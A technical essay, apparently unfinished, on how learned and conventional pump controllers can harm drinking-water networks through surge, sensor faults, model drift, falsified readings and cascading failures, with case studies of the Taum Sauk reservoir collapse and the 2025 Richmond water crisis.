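Low pressure can contaminate the water as well as inconvenience customers. Pipes leak outwards when the pressure inside is higher than that of the surrounding groundwater. When it is lower, groundwater enters through the same holes, or through faulty seals and flooded air valves. This can happen even when the pressure inside is positive. Three metres of groundwater above a pipe exert about 4.3 psi, so any lower pressure in the pipe lets water in.

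*The Potential for Health Risks from Intrusion of Contaminants*, a review by LeChevallier, Gullick and Karim for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), collects measurements of such events. In 2001, staff at one system shut down the main pumps for a routine test. Pressure near the treatment plant never fell below 18 psi, but several miles away it fell to −10 psi and stayed negative for 16 seconds. Staff repeated the test with the pump valves closing over 30 seconds instead of 20, and the pressure still went negative.

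In another system, a power cut at a pump station caused 24 seconds of negative pressure, with a low of −4.4 psi. Loggers in about ten systems rarely recorded negative pressure during routine operation, and every case they did record followed a power cut or some other pump shutdown.

LeChevallier and colleagues cite a study of 66 soil and water samples taken beside water mains at eight utilities, which found signs of faecal contamination in about half and viruses in 56%. They also cite a model of a power cut that lowered pressure for 30 seconds. In the model, with 10 feet (3 m) of groundwater above the pipe, a hole an eighth of an inch wide let in 1.2 gallons (4.5 litres) and a half-inch hole let in 18 gallons (68 litres).

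It is less certain how often the intrusion of contaminated water into pipes makes people ill. Two studies in the Montreal area found more stomach illness among people who drank tap water than among those whose water received further treatment. In a computer model of that network, a power cut produced negative pressure at more than 90% of the points. LeChevallier and colleagues suggest that intrusion and low levels of disinfectant could explain the illnesses, but nobody measured intrusion at the time.

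US utilities commonly use 20 psi, about 14 m of head, as the minimum pressure in the network. That leaves a margin over the pressure of most groundwater and allows for some pressure loss on higher ground. But a utility that reads its sensors once a minute can find every reading above the minimum and still miss a 16-second dip. LeChevallier and colleagues describe tests in which even a conventional chart recorder missed part of the drop, reading on average 10 psi higher than a fast logger.

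A wrong setpoint in a direct-pumped zone may cause a smaller pressure drop than a surge does, but the drop can last all night. An ordinary pressure alarm should detect it if there is a sensor at the high or distant point where pressure falls first.

### Wear on pumps and pipes

Low pressure at a pump's inlet causes cavitation. The pressure drops further as water enters the impeller, and if it falls to the water's vapour pressure, bubbles form along the vanes. The bubbles collapse where the pressure is higher and gradually damage the metal. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, raising the pump's speed makes this worse. If a controller speeds up the pumps during a demand peak while the source tank is running low, the higher speed and the lower inlet pressure both increase the risk. The minimum safe inlet pressure depends on the pump model, its speed and the flow.

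Reducing speed generally helps bearings and seals as long as the pump stays within its permitted flow range. But a drive can hold the pump at a speed that makes the shaft or its supports resonate. According to the Department of Energy, manufacturers often test a variable-speed pump at only one speed. A learned controller may settle on an untested speed because it looks efficient, and an energy meter will not detect any resulting vibration.

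Frequent starts also wear the motor. A large motor connected directly to the supply can draw six times its full-load current while starting, which heats its windings. A drive limits the starting current to about one and a half times full load. At the example station, a controller that can reverse its decision every 15 minutes could start the pumps up to 48 times a day, compared with twice under the level rule.

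Each stop also puts a load on the check valves and the main. If one of two parallel pumps stops, the other keeps up the pressure on the stopped pump's check valve, so water starts to flow backwards sooner and may slam the valve shut. Each stop produces several pressure swings in the main, and repeated swings can crack a pipe through fatigue, at a pressure it could withstand once. One stop an hour for 50 years would be nearly half a million stops.

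Ivan Stoianov of Imperial College London and his colleagues have tried to measure this load in working networks. In *Cumulative Pressure Induced Stress for Characterising Pressure Transients and Variability*, Stoianov and Hoskins (2017) sampled pressure 128 times a second and combined every cycle in a moving 24-hour period, large or small, into a single measure of stress. Konstantinou, Jara-Arriagada and Stoianov found that adding this measure to statistical models of pipe breaks made the models notably more accurate. This supports a link between pressure cycles and pipe breaks but does not prove that the cycles caused the breaks.

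Other evidence is mixed. Starczewska studied 64 cast iron pipes and found signs that large, brief, repeated surges damaged them. Measurements at 25 asbestos cement pipes also suggested surge damage. When she extended the analysis to 7,978 cast iron pipes using estimated surges, the result was inconclusive, possibly because the estimates were too rough.

Early damage may also be hard to find. *Fatigue and leakage behaviour of corroded cast iron pipes* (2026) found in laboratory tests that small cracks can close and stop leaking even under high water pressure. A year without leaks is therefore weak evidence that a new pumping pattern is harmless. The research does not yet give a universal limit on pressure cycles, but a utility can record pressure at a high sampling rate before and after installing a learned controller and investigate any increase in pressure cycling.

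### Water that stays too long

A controller can also cause harm by keeping the pressure steady and the tank full. Water loses its disinfectant as it ages, and the US National Academies list this loss among the health concerns in distribution systems. This is one reason operators let the tank level fall during the day.

At the example station, all the water passes through the tank, so an average day's demand replaces a full tank about two and a half times. Suppose instead that customers drew from the main and a single pipe both filled and emptied the tank. If the pumps matched demand exactly, almost no water would enter or leave the tank. If the tank held 7 m of water and the level swung by only half a metre a day, replacing the water would take at least 14 days. With a swing of 3 m twice a day, it would take little more than one day.

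A reward for high reserves and steady pumping would favour letting water stagnate in the tank. The utility can correct this by requiring a minimum daily exchange of water, but it should also measure disinfectant in the tank, because fresh water sometimes leaves through the pipe it entered by before it mixes with the old water.

### What an hourly simulation leaves out

Developers train many learned controllers on EPANET, the EPA's free simulator of water networks. It calculates the flows and pressures at one moment as though they were steady, updates the tank levels, and moves on to the next step, often an hour later. This works well for planning when to fill a tank. But it leaves out the physics of surge, which Stokes and colleagues describe with two equations, given here in simplified form:

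g ∂H/∂x + fV|V|/(2D) + ∂V/∂t = 0

(a²/g) ∂V/∂x + ∂H/∂t = 0

H is the head and V the velocity at distance x along the pipe and time t. D is the pipe's diameter, and f measures friction. The first equation describes how friction and differences in head change the water's speed. The second describes how differences in speed stretch or compress the water and so change its head. EPANET's steady calculation in effect sets both time terms, ∂V/∂t and ∂H/∂t, to zero. The modelled water then has no momentum and cannot be compressed, so no wave can form. Shortening the time step from an hour to a second would not restore these terms.

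If both pumps at the example station stop in such a simulation, the friction loss disappears and the head beside them falls by 3 m, from 60 m to 57 m. The real change could be more than 20 times as large. The other harms appear in these simulations to varying degrees.

| Harm | Time scale | In an hourly EPANET simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Surge and the groundwater it lets in | Seconds | Absent |
| Speed too low to lift water | Minutes | Zero flow appears, but not the overheating |
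| Low pressure from a wrong setpoint | Minutes to hours | Appears if it lasts until the next step |
| Cavitation and vibration | Weeks to years | Absent unless the developer adds separate checks |
| Frequent starts | Months to years | Countable, but only at the simulated steps |
| Pressure cycling | Years | Only the slow daily swings appear |
| Stale water | Days | Appears if the developer calculates water age |

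A surge simulator solves the full equations, but it needs far more computing. With the example main divided into 100 m sections, the wave would cross each one in about 0.09 seconds, so simulating an hour would take roughly 40,000 steps. Training a controller on years of simulated operation at that resolution would rarely be practical. Engineers can instead run the surge simulator on a small set of severe stops and starts, then use the results to set fixed limits on how fast the controller may change the flow.

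Without those limits, the controller learns in training that abrupt stops carry no penalty. A larger penalty for pressure violations would not help, because the violations never appear in the simulated pressure. The controller could run for thousands of simulated years without a recorded violation and still break the water column on its first day at the station.

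## Faulty sensors and outdated models

A controller can overfill or empthe tank if it receives a false water level, even when it has sound limits on how fast it changes the flow. A false reading often looks as plausible on the screen as a correct one. A controller can also make errors with accurate readings if the pumps, pipes or customers have changed since its model was built.

### How readings go wrong

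*HydroJEV* (Mu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) simulates eight kinds of sensor fault to study how software might find the cause of an alarm in a water network. Six of them cover most of what can happen to a level reading. The other two are gain errors, which make the reading wrong by a fixed percentage and act much like an offset, and spikes, which act like brief noise.

The table traces each fault at the example station on a night when both pumps are filling the tank. The level rule stops them when the water reaches 7 m. The learned controller makes a new decision every 15 minutes.

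| Fault in the level reading | Level rule | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen at 5 m | Pumps run until the tank overflows | May stop at its usual hour or keep pumping, since every plan starts from 5 m |
| Offset, 0.5 m low | Pumps stop at a true 7.5 m | Pumps more than necessary, sometimes at the high price |
| Drift, 2 cm lower each day | Tank fills slightly higher each day | Schedule shifts slightly each day |
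| Noise, 10 cm either way | Pumps stop up to 5 minutes early | May reverse its choice at successive decisions |
| Dropout to zero | Pumps run until the tank overflows | Depends on how the software treats a zero |
| One hour late | Pumps stop about 8 minutes after the tank begins to overflow | Combines an old level with current demand |

The level rule is less affected by noise because its start and stop levels are 3 m apart. It is also less exposed to late data because the PLC reads the sensor on site. A learned controller may run in a control room or a remote data centre, and CISA and its partners warn that connecting AI to cloud-based SCADA can delay data.

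The controller's response to a lost sensor signal needs to be decided in advance. Some software keeps the last good value when a signal disappears, which turns a dropout into a frozen reading that is harder to notice. Whoever approves the installation should ask what value the controller receives when a sensor cable breaks.

Filtering can deal with noise. *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026) tests a filter on a flow-control problem unrelated to water networks. The filter predicts the next sensor value and gives each new measurement a weight of one tenth. With filtered readings, an existing controller did almost as well as one trained for the new conditions. But a filter like this responds slowly to real changes it does not predict. It needs about 7 readings to register half of a sudden change and 22 to register nine-tenths.

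### Readings that never occurred in training

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts them until the formula produces good actions for the states in the training data. After that, it produces an action for any input, including an impossible one. In a common design, the network scores each action and the controller carries out the highest-scoring one. For example, scores of 41 for running both pumps and 12 for waiting would mean that pumping is much better if the sensor readings are correct, but the wide gap is not evidence that the readings are correct.

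In a simulator without sensor faults, the level, flows and pump states always agree because the same equations produce them all. A controller trained there never encounters conflicting readings. If the level reading later freezes at 5 m, a controller that uses only current readings receives an ordinary state, such as 5 m at 02:00 with both pumps on. A controller that also uses the past few hours receives three hours of full pumping with no rise in level. That never happened in training, so its action depends on how its formula extrapolates beyond the training data.

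Predictive control is also vulnerable to faulty level readings, because it starts every forecast from the measured level. If the sensor reads 1.6 m low, a forecast limit of 7.5 m corresponds to a true level of 9.1 m, so a tank 8 m deep can overflow while the forecast stays within the limit.

Salaorni (2021), in *Optimal Real-Time Control of a Water Distribution System undergoing cyber-attacks*, tested a reinforcement-learning controller on false readings in a simulated network with two pumps and two tanks. The controller trained on 50 simulated weeks of correct readings, then received false tank levels, either nearly empty or nearly full, for 18 hours at a time. Salaorni writes that the false levels left it "totally fooled" when demand was low. It used the pumps much as it had with correct readings. Its reward rose quickly, as if its control had improved, because the false levels hid the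 risk of overflow.

A second controller was trained with false readings included and received a perfect alarm signal whenever they were present. It met 90–95% of demand during the attacks, with little risk of overflow. The first had met about 86% during the attacks and did no better with correct readings (85–86%), so much of the gain may come from better training in general. Salaorni also observed that the second controller seemed to ignore the attacks, and described both controllers' training as too short. *Optimal real-time control of water distribution systems undergoing cyber-physical attacks*, a later conference summary by Murillo, Salaorni and Taormina, reports that a controller met demand without overflowing the tanks, again in simulation.

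### A frozen level

Software can detect a frozen level reading if the station has flow meters on both sides of the tank, because the difference between the two flows shows how fast the level should be changing. At night with both pumps on, 200 L/s enters the example tank and 40 L/s leaves it, so the level should rise by 0.29 m in 15 minutes. If the reading stays still, an alarm set to a mismatch of 0.2 m will go off in about 10 minutes. That threshold leaves some room for waves and noise.

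Even if the reading freezes just below the 7 m stop level, the alarm sounds when the true level is about 7.2 m, 42 minutes before the tank would overflow.

The check takes longer to detect a frozen reading when inflow and demand are close. During a peak with both pumps on, inflow equals demand, so the true level stays constant and a frozen reading remains correct, causing no mismatch. When demand drops to 120 L/s at 10:00, the mismatch takes about 21 minutes to reach the threshold.

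Switching to the fallback control would not solve this problem, because the level rule uses the same sensor and would keep the pumps running as the learned controller did. To handle a sensor fault, the fallback needs a different measurement or a timetable that does not depend on the level.

### A slow drift

If the sensor's reading drifts down by 2 cm a day, it will be 1.6 m too low after 80 days. A tank shown as 80% full, at 6.4 m, will then actually be at its 8 m rim and overflowing. Under the level rule, overflows would begin after about 50 days, when a reading of 7 m corresponds to a true level of 8 m.

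A daily water balance cannot detect this drift. The station moves 10,368 m³ on an average day, so a 1% error in the measured flow is about 104 m³, or 0.2 m of depth in the tank. The drift adds only a tenth of that a day. Summing the balance over many days does not help much. If the flow error varies at random from day to day, it accumulates to about 1.9 m over 80 days, which is more than the drift. If the error is instead a constant bias, 0.1% is enough to look identical to the drift.

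The 10-minute check would raise an alarm, because the level stops rising once the tank overflows. By then, about 100 m³ of treated water would have spilled.

Upward sensor drift is harder to notice because nothing spills. After 80 days, the pumps would start when the sensor showed 4 m but the true level was 2.4 m. If they failed to start during peak demand, the water would last 1 hour 40 minutes instead of 2 hours 47 minutes.

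An independent instrument, such as a pressure gauge on the main beyond the check valves, can reveal the drift in either direction. When the pumps are off, the water in the main is still, so the pressure at the bottom shows the height of the water in the tank. A gauge with a range of 100 m and an accuracy of 0.5% of that range (assumed figures) is correct to within 0.5 m and would reveal the drift after about 25 days, well before the first overflow. A technician with a tape measure could find it sooner, and an independent high-level switch would limit the damage if nobody noticed the drift. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors and their own senses.

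Software can detect a fault without a second instrument when the level reading differs from the level calculated from the measured flows by more than the meters' error. This check catches frozen readings, dropouts, heavy noise and sudden offsets. The level in the example tank can't change by more than 2.4 cm a minute in normal use, so a sudden jump of 0.5 m must be false. Late data is also easy to detect if the sensor timestamps each reading. Detecting a slow drift, or an offset present since installation, requires a second instrument that does not share the first one's fault.

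### The Taum Sauk reservoir failure

Displaced level sensors contributed to the collapse of the mountaintop reservoir at Taum Sauk, a pumped-storage plant in Missouri, on 14 December 2005. The plant pumped water up to the reservoir and later released it through turbines to generate electricity. Operators at a distant control centre started the pumps, and a PLC, rather than a learned controller, stopped them at fixed levels. Nobody was on site during the nightly filling, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Report shows Ameren Corp. moved alarm gauges before dam collapse*.

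*Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006) presents the findings of an independent panel that investigated for the federal energy regulator. In 2004, the owner, AmerenUE, lined the reservoir to reduce leaks and installed new pressure sensors near the bottom. These sensors measure the water level from the pressure of the water above them, so they read low if raised. The installers did not anchor the sensors' protective pipes to the concrete, to avoid piercing the new liner. The flow from the pumps pushed the pipes sideways and pulled the sensors upwards.

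Staff had several warnings. In September 2005, they found the water within 10 cm of the top of the wall, higher than they expected from the readings. They removed one of the three sensors from the average and added 0.4 feet (12 cm) to the result. In October, they saw that the pipes had moved and lowered the stop levels by 2 feet (0.6 m). But on 13 December, a separate pressure gauge at the power plant showed the water 4.2 feet (1.3 m) higher than the reservoir sensors did, so the lower stop levels made up for less than half of the error.

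That night, the indicated level stayed flat for about 12 minutes while two pumps raised the true level by about 2 feet (0.6 m). The panel concluded that the sensors were probably rising with the water. A check like the one for the frozen level would have detected a 0.2 m mismatch in about 4 minutes.

The PLC stopped one pump at 04:39. An operator stopped the other by hand at 05:15, when the display showed the water 1 m below the lowest point of the wall. By the panel's estimate, water had been flowing over that point since about 05:07.

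Two backup probes should have stopped the pumps when water touched them. The upper probe was 0.7 feet (21 cm) above the lowest point of the wall and higher than 33 of the wall's panels, so water could spill over without reaching it. Originally, either probe could stop the pumps, but AmerenUE had changed the logic so that both had to stay wet for 60 seconds. The probes worked when investigators tested them after the collapse.

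The panel could not establish who had raised the probes or why. A state utility commission report later found that the plant's manager and a contractor had moved them a year before the collapse, according to the Southeast Missourian's *PSC Taum Sauk collapse was Ameren management failure*.

The overflow eroded the rock embankment until about 720 feet (220 m) of it gave way, and the reservoir emptied within 25 minutes. The reservoir had no spillway to carry away excess water. More than a billion gallons ran down the mountain, knocked a house off its foundation and injured three children, according to ENR's *Independent Panel Named to Investigate Missouri Reservoir Failure*.

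A drinking-water tank is much smaller than the Taum Sauk reservoir, and an adequate overflow pipe would carry excess water away without a collapse, but the same instrument failures could happen at either kind of site. Sensors on one loose mounting can all move together, so averaging their readings offers little protection. A backup probe has to sit below the lowest point where water can escape, and someone has to measure that point. A learned controller would not have helped at Taum Sauk if it had received only the same false level readings.

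The Southeast Missourian reports that AmerenUE filled the reservoir as high as possible because every foot of water meant profitable generation. A pump controller rewarded for buying cheap electricity may have a similar reason to fill a tank close to its limit, where a small sensor error is enough to cause an overflow.

### When the station changes

A model can become less accurate when it receives data unlike its training data, for example because the process it controls has changed. CISA and its partners call this AI model drift. At a pump station, a worn impeller, a new main or a new housing estate may cause it.

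Suppose wear reduces the flow from the example pumps from 200 to 180 L/s. A controller still set for 200 L/s will predict a steady tank level during a peak, but the level will fall by 0.43 m in three hours. Pumping a day's supply will take 16 hours instead of 14.4. If the controller kept to its old timetable, the tank would lose about 2 m a day. In practice, the controller reads the level before each decision and can correct some of the error, but it may have to do so when electricity is expensive or after the reserve has shrunk.

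Changes in the pipe matter less at this station because static lift makes up most of the head. With the pump curve assumed earlier, doubling the friction in the main would reduce the flow only to about 185 L/s.

Growth in demand is more serious. If new housing raises demand by 20%, the peak reaches 240 L/s, more than the two pumps can deliver together, so the tank level falls 0.86 m over a three-hour peak. If demand never exceeded 200 L/s in training, the controller was not trained on a case where the level falls while both pumps are running.

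The level rule has no predictive model to go out of date. When the pumps wear, the rule keeps them running longer. But the utility chose the 4 m start level for a certain peak demand, so that level also needs review when demand grows.

A utility can look for model drift by recording the tank level the controller predicts for an hour ahead and comparing it with the later measurement. If the predictions are consistently too high or consistently too low for weeks, either the station or an instrument has changed. A flow meter that reads 10% low can make a sound pump look worn, but the tank fills more slowly only if the pump really is worn. Staff should check the tank's fill rate before they retrain the controller, or it may learn the meter's error as if the pumps had changed.

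CISA and its partners advise owners to update and validate AI models regularly. After a known change, such as a new pump, the utility can also return the controller to advisory mode until its predictions match the measurements again.

### Readings falsified on purpose

Intruders have gained access to control systems at water utilities, and someone who can alter a sensor reading can cause the same harm as a faulty sensor. Deliberate changes can be harder to detect because the false values may stay within the normal range.

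Researchers often test detection software on data from BATADAL, the Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms. This competition provided hourly SCADA records, including periods with attacks, from a network with seven tanks and eleven pumps. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026) notes that the records are entirely simulated.

In *PIA*, Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026) had a large language model write physical checks for this network, then tested them against normal data. For example, a pump that is off should have no flow, and a tank's level should match the flows around it. The finished checks run as fixed formulas without the language model. The best version raised an alarm in 87% of the hours under attack. The strongest of six statistical and neural-network detectors did so in 35%, with a similar proportion of false alarms.

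The difference comes from what each method compares. A false level reading can look normal for the time of day and still contradict the pressure at a neighbouring station. The dataset is public and may have been in the language model's training data. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the result, however, because the model did almost as well when the researchers hid all the signal names and most of the plant description.

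In one attack, the controller received a false level while the level reported to the control room stayed in its normal range. Every detector missed most of that attack. A utility can make such an attack easier to detect by recording the value the controller actually used and comparing it with the sensor's own output. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues also do not settle how to revise the checks when the plant changes. A check based on an old pump's performance could raise false alarms as soon as staff replace the pump.

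Detection can also take hours. *Cyber-Attack Detection*, a thesis on a storage unit of the Dutch water company Dunea, describes a model-based method that detected every simulated attack. When an attack began while the reservoir was draining, though, the method sometimes did not detect it until refilling started. The example station's pumps are idle from 00:06 to 06:50 under the level rule, so a similar delay there could last most of the night.

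Finding the cause of a mismatch is harder still. Mu and colleagues used software to sort simulated events into attacks, physical faults, normal changes and sensor faults. Their fast screening model scored 0.62–0.64 (1 is perfect) on familiar event types. A classifier trained on labelled examples scored 0.36–0.42 lower than the screening model on event types it had not been trained on.

The first response therefore has to be safe whatever the cause turns out to be. If the example tank is nearly full at midnight, stopping the pumps gives staff hours to find out whether a sensor has failed, the main has burst or someone has altered a reading. If the tank is near 4 m before the evening peak, stopping the pumps could leave customers without water in less than three hours. The utility has to work out the safe response for each situation in advance.

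## How one failure spreads through the network

An abrupt pump stop or a frozen level sensor can do all its damage at one site. In a cascading failure, one failure changes the load on other equipment, or the information that people and controllers receive, and this change causes the next failure. Because failures can spread this way, anyone who approves unsupervised operation at one station is also making a decision about neighbouring stations.

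In a water network, the next failure may come hours after the first. Tanks keep supplying customers after a pipe has failed, so pressure at the tap can stay normal until the tanks run out. *Markov Decision Process Approximation Methods for Water Distribution Network Inspection and Maintenance* (Seo, Eisenberg and Huang, 2026) studied this delay in a model of the network serving two of the US Virgin Islands. Some combinations of tank levels and trends pointed to one particular broken pipe, which could help a utility that has no sensors on its pipes. But the same levels could result from different situations, depending on how long ago a pipe had failed. A controller that uses only current tank levels may therefore be unable to detect a cascade that has already begun.

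### Through pumps, pipes and tanks

Suppose both pumps at the example station trip just after 17:55, with the tank at 4 m and customers drawing 200 L/s. The surge breaks the main, so the tank loses water back down the main to the break as well as to customers. If 150 L/s escapes through the break, the tank will be empty in 1 hour 35 minutes instead of 2 hours 47 minutes.

To keep up the pressure, an operator opens a valve to the neighbouring zone, where a second invented station with identical pumps sends water straight to customers at 60 m of head. Once that station supplies both zones, the head at its outlet falls to 50 m. A centrifugal pump delivers more water against less head, so the flow rises from 200 to about 258 L/s on the pump curve assumed earlier. If the pumps' efficiency drops from 80% to 70% at that flow, their motors need 23% more power. An overload relay set 15% above the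 normal load would stop them, leaving both zones without pumps.

The relay in this example works correctly and saves the motors, but it also passes the failure on to the second zone. Closing a valve between the tank and the break, or opening the connection to the neighbouring zone only partway, could stop the cascade earlier.

Parts of this sequence have happened before, but the full sequence has only been calculated. One British case shows how a network can lose the spare capacity that would contain such failures. In March 2018, pipe bursts left thousands of homes across the UK without drinking water, according to *Hydraulically informed graph theoretic measure of link criticality*. Bursts rose by 4,000% in some areas while household consumption rose by 20%, and the interruptions worsened over several days. The paper attributes this partly to utilities' earlier decisions to divide their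 networks into areas with a single feed and to reduce pressure aggressively. Lower pressure also produced most of the savings at Poznań, so a utility seeking the same savings should check how much spare capacity it would lose.

### What network studies have found

Researchers have studied cascades mostly by removing one part of a simulated network and recalculating the pressures. Shuang, Zhang and Yuan (2014), in *Node vulnerability of water distribution networks under cascading failures*, did this for nodes, the points where pipes meet or customers draw water. In their case study, 70.59% of the node failures triggered further failures. The network was probably very small, because 70.59% is 12 out of 17 and the team used a 17-node network in a follow-up study, which Ferdousi (2016) summarises in *A Cascade-Based Emergency Model for Water Distribution Network*.

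*Performance and Reliability Analysis of Water Distribution Systems under Cascading Failures* (2014) simulates pipe failures by closing 38 of the 40 pipes, one at a time, in a network with two reservoirs and 25 demand nodes. If the head at a node then falls below 50 m or rises too far above its normal value, the model shuts the node and the pipes downstream of it and recalculates the flows. It repeats these steps until nothing else fails.

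In the worst case, the network could meet only about 20% of demand after losing one pipe at the 7 a.m. peak. The worst case at 2 a.m. was 99.9% if nodes could tolerate 30% more than their normal head, but 11% if they could tolerate only 5% more, because low demand at night raises the pressure. Night is therefore not always the safest time to take a pipe out of service.

To reliably find the pipes whose failure would do the most damage, a utility has to calculate the hydraulics. A map or repair history alone is not enough, because the most damaging pipes were neither the most likely to break nor on the largest number of shortest paths through the network. Newer methods include this calculation. *Dynamic Centrality Measures for Water Distribution Network Hydraulics* (2026), for example, ranks the influence of pipes in 80 synthetic networks.

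However, the model's rules probably exaggerate how far failures spread, because real pipes do not close themselves when the pressure falls, and crews would intervene. Reservoirs fed this network by gravity, so the study does not cover overloaded pumps or draining tanks.

*Compound Environmental Operating Stress and Cyber-Induced Pump Disruption in Water Distribution Networks* (Dursunoglu and Dursunoglu, 2026) reports simulations of 192 pump outages in two standard test networks. Four-hour outages left no demand unmet. Twelve-hour outages left an average of 405 m³ unmet, about 3% of demand, in the network with one pump and one tank, but the larger network, with two pumps and three tanks, still met all demand.

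In 65 of the 192 cases, pressures returned to within 0.5 m of their values in a matching simulation without an outage, stayed there for an hour and then moved away again. Customers may not notice such a relapse, because a pump restarting at a different hour is enough to cause one. But an hour of normal pressure does not show that the network has settled. The simulation used 15-minute steps, which leave out surge, and it excluded any damage the outage might cause to other equipment. It therefore measures how well storage absorbs an outage but not how likely a cascade is.

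Utilities can also test combinations of failures. *Vulnerabilities in Water Distribution Systems Using N-k Contingency Analysis* adapts a power-grid method in which engineers remove several components at once and calculate how much service remains. The paper includes failures of the power and telecommunications that a water network depends on.

### When power and communications fail together

A power cut stops the pumps and can also cut off the measurements that would show they have stopped. At the example station, batteries may keep the SCADA panel running, but its messages also need a working radio mast or telephone exchange. If that equipment loses power too, the control room has only old readings, and so does a learned controller in a remote data centre.

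*Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026) explains that power and communications also depend on each other, because grid operators need communications to monitor and control the grid, and communications equipment needs electricity. However, in the simulations of *Data-Calibrated Climate Outage Stress Testing for Joint Power-Communication Networks* (2026), failures spread only to a limited extent beyond the damaged substations and their communications equipment, and losses grew roughly in proportion to the damaged area. The model assumed that communications equipment would fail along with its substation, so only the limited spread beyond the substations is a finding.

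*A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) cites a simulation in which power cuts from a hurricane reduced the resilience of the drinking-water supply by nearly 50%. In another study it cites, placing local energy sources near pump stations raised resilience by about 13%. Richmond, Virginia, lost both pumping and telemetry in a real incident.

### Richmond, January 2025

A power cut of about 80 minutes at Richmond's water treatment plant left the city without a normal supply for days. Operators ran the main pumps largely by hand, typing speeds into SCADA and watching the flows and levels, and no learned controller was involved.

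The state health department commissioned the engineering firm SEH's *Richmond Water Works Root Cause Analysis and Needs Assessment* (2025), and the city commissioned an after-action report from another engineering firm, HNTB. SEH traces the disaster to a weakness in the plant's layout. Water flows by gravity through filters into a small underground tank called the clearwell, and pumps lift it out. If the pumps stop, valves at the filters must close within minutes, or the clearwell overflows into basements that contain pump motors and electrical equipment.

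| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 January, 05:45 | The main power feed fails in a winter storm, and the automatic switch to a second feed does not work |
| Within a minute | Backup batteries fail, SCADA loses valid readings and the filter valves stay open |
| 05:55 | Water in the basement is 6 feet (1.8 m) deep |
| About 06:30 | The electrical supervisor arrives |
| 07:05 | Electrical staff restore power, but water has already damaged pumps and electrical equipment |
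| 08:20 | The flood recedes after staff close the filter inlets by hand |
| About 16:30 | The city tells customers to boil their water |
| Evening | Customers begin to lose service |
| About midnight | Valid SCADA readings return after 18 hours |
| 7 January, about 08:00 | The plant resumes limited production |
| 9 January | Minimum pressure returns across the network |
| 11 January | The city lifts the boil-water advisory |

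The second power feed was working throughout. For more than 20 years, managers had saved money in winter by running the treatment plant from one feed and relying on an automatic switch to bring in the other, but the switch had a burned-out coil. The batteries that should have closed the valves were past their useful life, and nobody had scheduled tests for them, even though their power units had failed in 2021 and 2022. SEH names this lack of maintenance and testing as the root cause.

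Staff followed the emergency checklist and started portable pumps, which could remove about 220 L/s while some 2,600 L/s was entering the clearwell. Closing the filter inlets worked better, but it took at least half an hour. The backup generators needed a qualified electrician to start them, and none was on site. The Richmonder's *Richmond water plant didn’t have copy of emergency manual* reports that the electricity company did not hear of the outage for an hour.

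The investigators disagree on how much difference more staff would have made. SEH calculates that an electrician on site could not have restored power before 06:35, when water was already rising around the pumps. It concludes that extra staff and training would probably not have changed the outcome that morning. The City of Richmond (2025), summarising HNTB's report, lists inadequate staffing and training among the factors contributing to the disruption.

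These findings are compatible if they concern different periods. Once the valves stayed open, nobody could have reached them safely in the three to five minutes before the basement flooded. But people could have tested the batteries months earlier, and better coordination could have shortened the recovery. For example, someone switched off the waste pumps by hand without telling the operators, who then started cleaning the filters and caused a second flood. Manual work, including drying out equipment and replacing valve parts, also got the plant running again.

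The failure spread beyond the plant. One pump station, Byrd Park Main, was running unattended with no SCADA connection. It kept pumping after the plant shut down and emptied tanks that it shared with another station, Korah 3. Korah 3 then could not run, and the pressure in its pipeline fell. Some valves in one half of the treatment plant needed that pressure to move, so staff had to restart the other half first. SEH estimates that this took an extra hour or two. An interlock that stopped Byrd Park Main's pumps at a low tank level could have kept it from disabling Korah 3.

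At about 08:05, while the plant was producing no water, Richmond's utilities director told neighbouring Chesterfield County that the power problem was over. The county went back to drawing its normal amount of water, which added to the load on the city's system. Half of the city's largest reservoir was also out of service for roof repairs, which removed 13–14 hours of supply. Having the whole reservoir in service would have shortened the outage but not prevented it, because full production took 66 hours to return.

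The boil-water advisory covered about 230,000 residents, and the state health department called the crisis "completely avoidable", according to WSLS's *‘Completely avoidable’: VDH report on Richmond’s 2025 water crisis released* (2025). The city has since made the use of two active power feeds permanent.

### The same software at every station

Neighbouring stations can back each other up only if they do not fail together. Suppose each of two stations is out of action on 1% of days. If their failures are independent, both will be out on the same day about once in 27 years. If a fifth of each station's failures come from shared software and affect both stations at once, both will be out about once every 16 months.

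In a common-cause failure, one error affects several stations at once, rather than one station disabling another. The error can come from a model that developers copied between stations, a shared data feed or a software update. It removes the spare capacity that would have contained a later fault.

Suppose ten stations like the invented one receive the same demand forecast, and the weather feed wrongly reports a cool day during a heatwave. The forecast demand at each station is 120 L/s from 17:00 to 20:00, so each controller plans to keep its pumps off and calculates that its tank will fall from 6 m to 3.4 m. If demand is really 200 L/s and the controllers do not revise their plans, all ten tanks will fall to 1.7 m on the same evening, and no station will have water to spare for the others.

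Updating one station first and waiting a few days would protect the rest from an obviously faulty update. But a flaw that appears only in rare conditions, such as a heatwave, could still affect every station if they have all been running the same model for months.

This kind of spread is hypothetical for learned pump controllers, but conventional systems have failed in a similar way. In May 2022, a faulty backup power unit stopped the virtual machines that ran SCADA at Richmond, leaving both halves of the treatment plant without it for five hours. A similar failure could affect many plants at a utility such as Vitens, which plans to run OPIR at every production plant.

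### Stations that compete for water

Controllers can also cause problems when each works as designed. Suppose the example station and an identical neighbour draw water through the same 3 km of 600 mm supply main, from a source tank whose water level is 12 m above the pumps. Each station has its own controller, and both delay pumping until electricity becomes cheaper at 20:00.

If one station runs alone at 200 L/s, friction in the supply main uses 3 m of head and leaves 9 m (about 13 psi) at the pump inlets. If both run, they draw about 335 L/s together, and friction uses 8.4 m and leaves 3.6 m (about 5 psi). An automatic cutoff at 10 psi, the minimum Virginia sets, would stop the pumps at both stations. The inlet pressure would then recover. With their tanks still low and electricity still cheap, both controllers would restart the pumps and trigger the cutoff again.

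Each controller's model could accurately predict the level in its own tank but not this problem, because its state does not include the neighbour's pumping. Adding inlet pressure to the state would help a controller react, but avoiding the conflict in advance requires a shared schedule or a rule about which station starts first. Byrd Park Main is an observed case of one station taking another's water, but the conflict between two optimisers has only been calculated.

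### Low tanks at the same hour

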